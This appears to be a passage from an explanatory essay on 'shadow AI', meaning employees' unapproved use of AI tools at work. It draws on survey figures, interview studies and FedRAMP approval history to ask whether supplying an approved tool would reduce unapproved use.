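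*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), named after the security industry's term for AI that staff use without approval, summarises the largest survey, a 2025 global study of 48,000 people. In that study, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, and free public tools were more common (70%) than those supplied by the employer (42%). Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

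Breaking an AI policy is different from using an unapproved tool, so the 44% is not the share of employees who use one. An employee who pastes a secret contract into an approved chatbot may break the policy, while one who uses a public chatbot may break no rule if the employer has none. Similarly, a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work, but this is not always against the rules. Microsoft also sells AI to employers who would like to replace those tools.

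Official surveys may not ask whether an employer approved the AI its workers use. The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024 asked whether people used AI at work "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT as one example. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses the answers to measure how far generative AI has spread, but they don't show whether the employer bought the tool or banned it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) describes widespread unapproved use in critical infrastructure such as power and water, for tasks like drafting documents and reviewing code. It relies heavily on industry surveys, whose sponsors may benefit from alarm about the problem.

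Interviews give a better idea of why people take the risk. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) studied blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom had worked under a ban on generative AI. Some admitted using it secretly. AI could spare them awkward work with a screen reader while colleagues waited in a meeting. One participant with supervisory duties had "turned a blind eye" when other people's work seemed to improve with AI. A ban is hard to enforce if supervisors also benefit when employees break it. But because these employees faced a ban, their behaviour does not show what they would have done if approval had been slow.

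### Would an approved tool replace the others?

An approved tool should reduce unapproved use if it is good enough. Suppose a public chatbot saves an analyst two hours a week, and the risk of a reprimand matters as much to the analyst as losing one hour. With no approved tool, the analyst uses the chatbot. If the employer supplies a tool that saves an hour and a half, the chatbot saves only half an hour more, which is not worth the risk. If the approved tool saves only half an hour, the chatbot saves an hour and a half more, and the analyst keeps using it.

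By FedRAMP's own account, the requirements of its old system led suppliers to make separate government versions that were worse and more expensive than their commercial products. The gap has not entirely closed, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says the approved version does not initially include every commercial feature.

In the global survey, 70% used public tools and 42% used employer-provided ones, so at least 12% used both, or at least 29% of those who used an employer's tool. Some of them may have had permission to use public tools, and others might have used public tools even more if their employer had not provided an alternative.

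Privacy is another reason to keep using a public tool. FedRAMP's priority rules required a chatbot to have a single work login and real-time analytics, features that can help an employer see who uses it. People who would rather hide their AI use, as 61% in the survey had done, may not want the approved tool even if it is free and excellent, much as a Lima owner who dreaded inspections did not want a free licence.

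None of this evidence follows the same employees before and after they got an approved tool, so it cannot show how much unapproved use would fall. A US government agreement could make such a comparison possible. In September 2026 OpenAI and GSA agreed to waive ChatGPT's licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Usage charges fell by half. If agencies adopt the offer at different times, researchers could compare visits to other chatbots from the networks of early and late adopters. They would need another way to count employees who use chatbots on their own phones.
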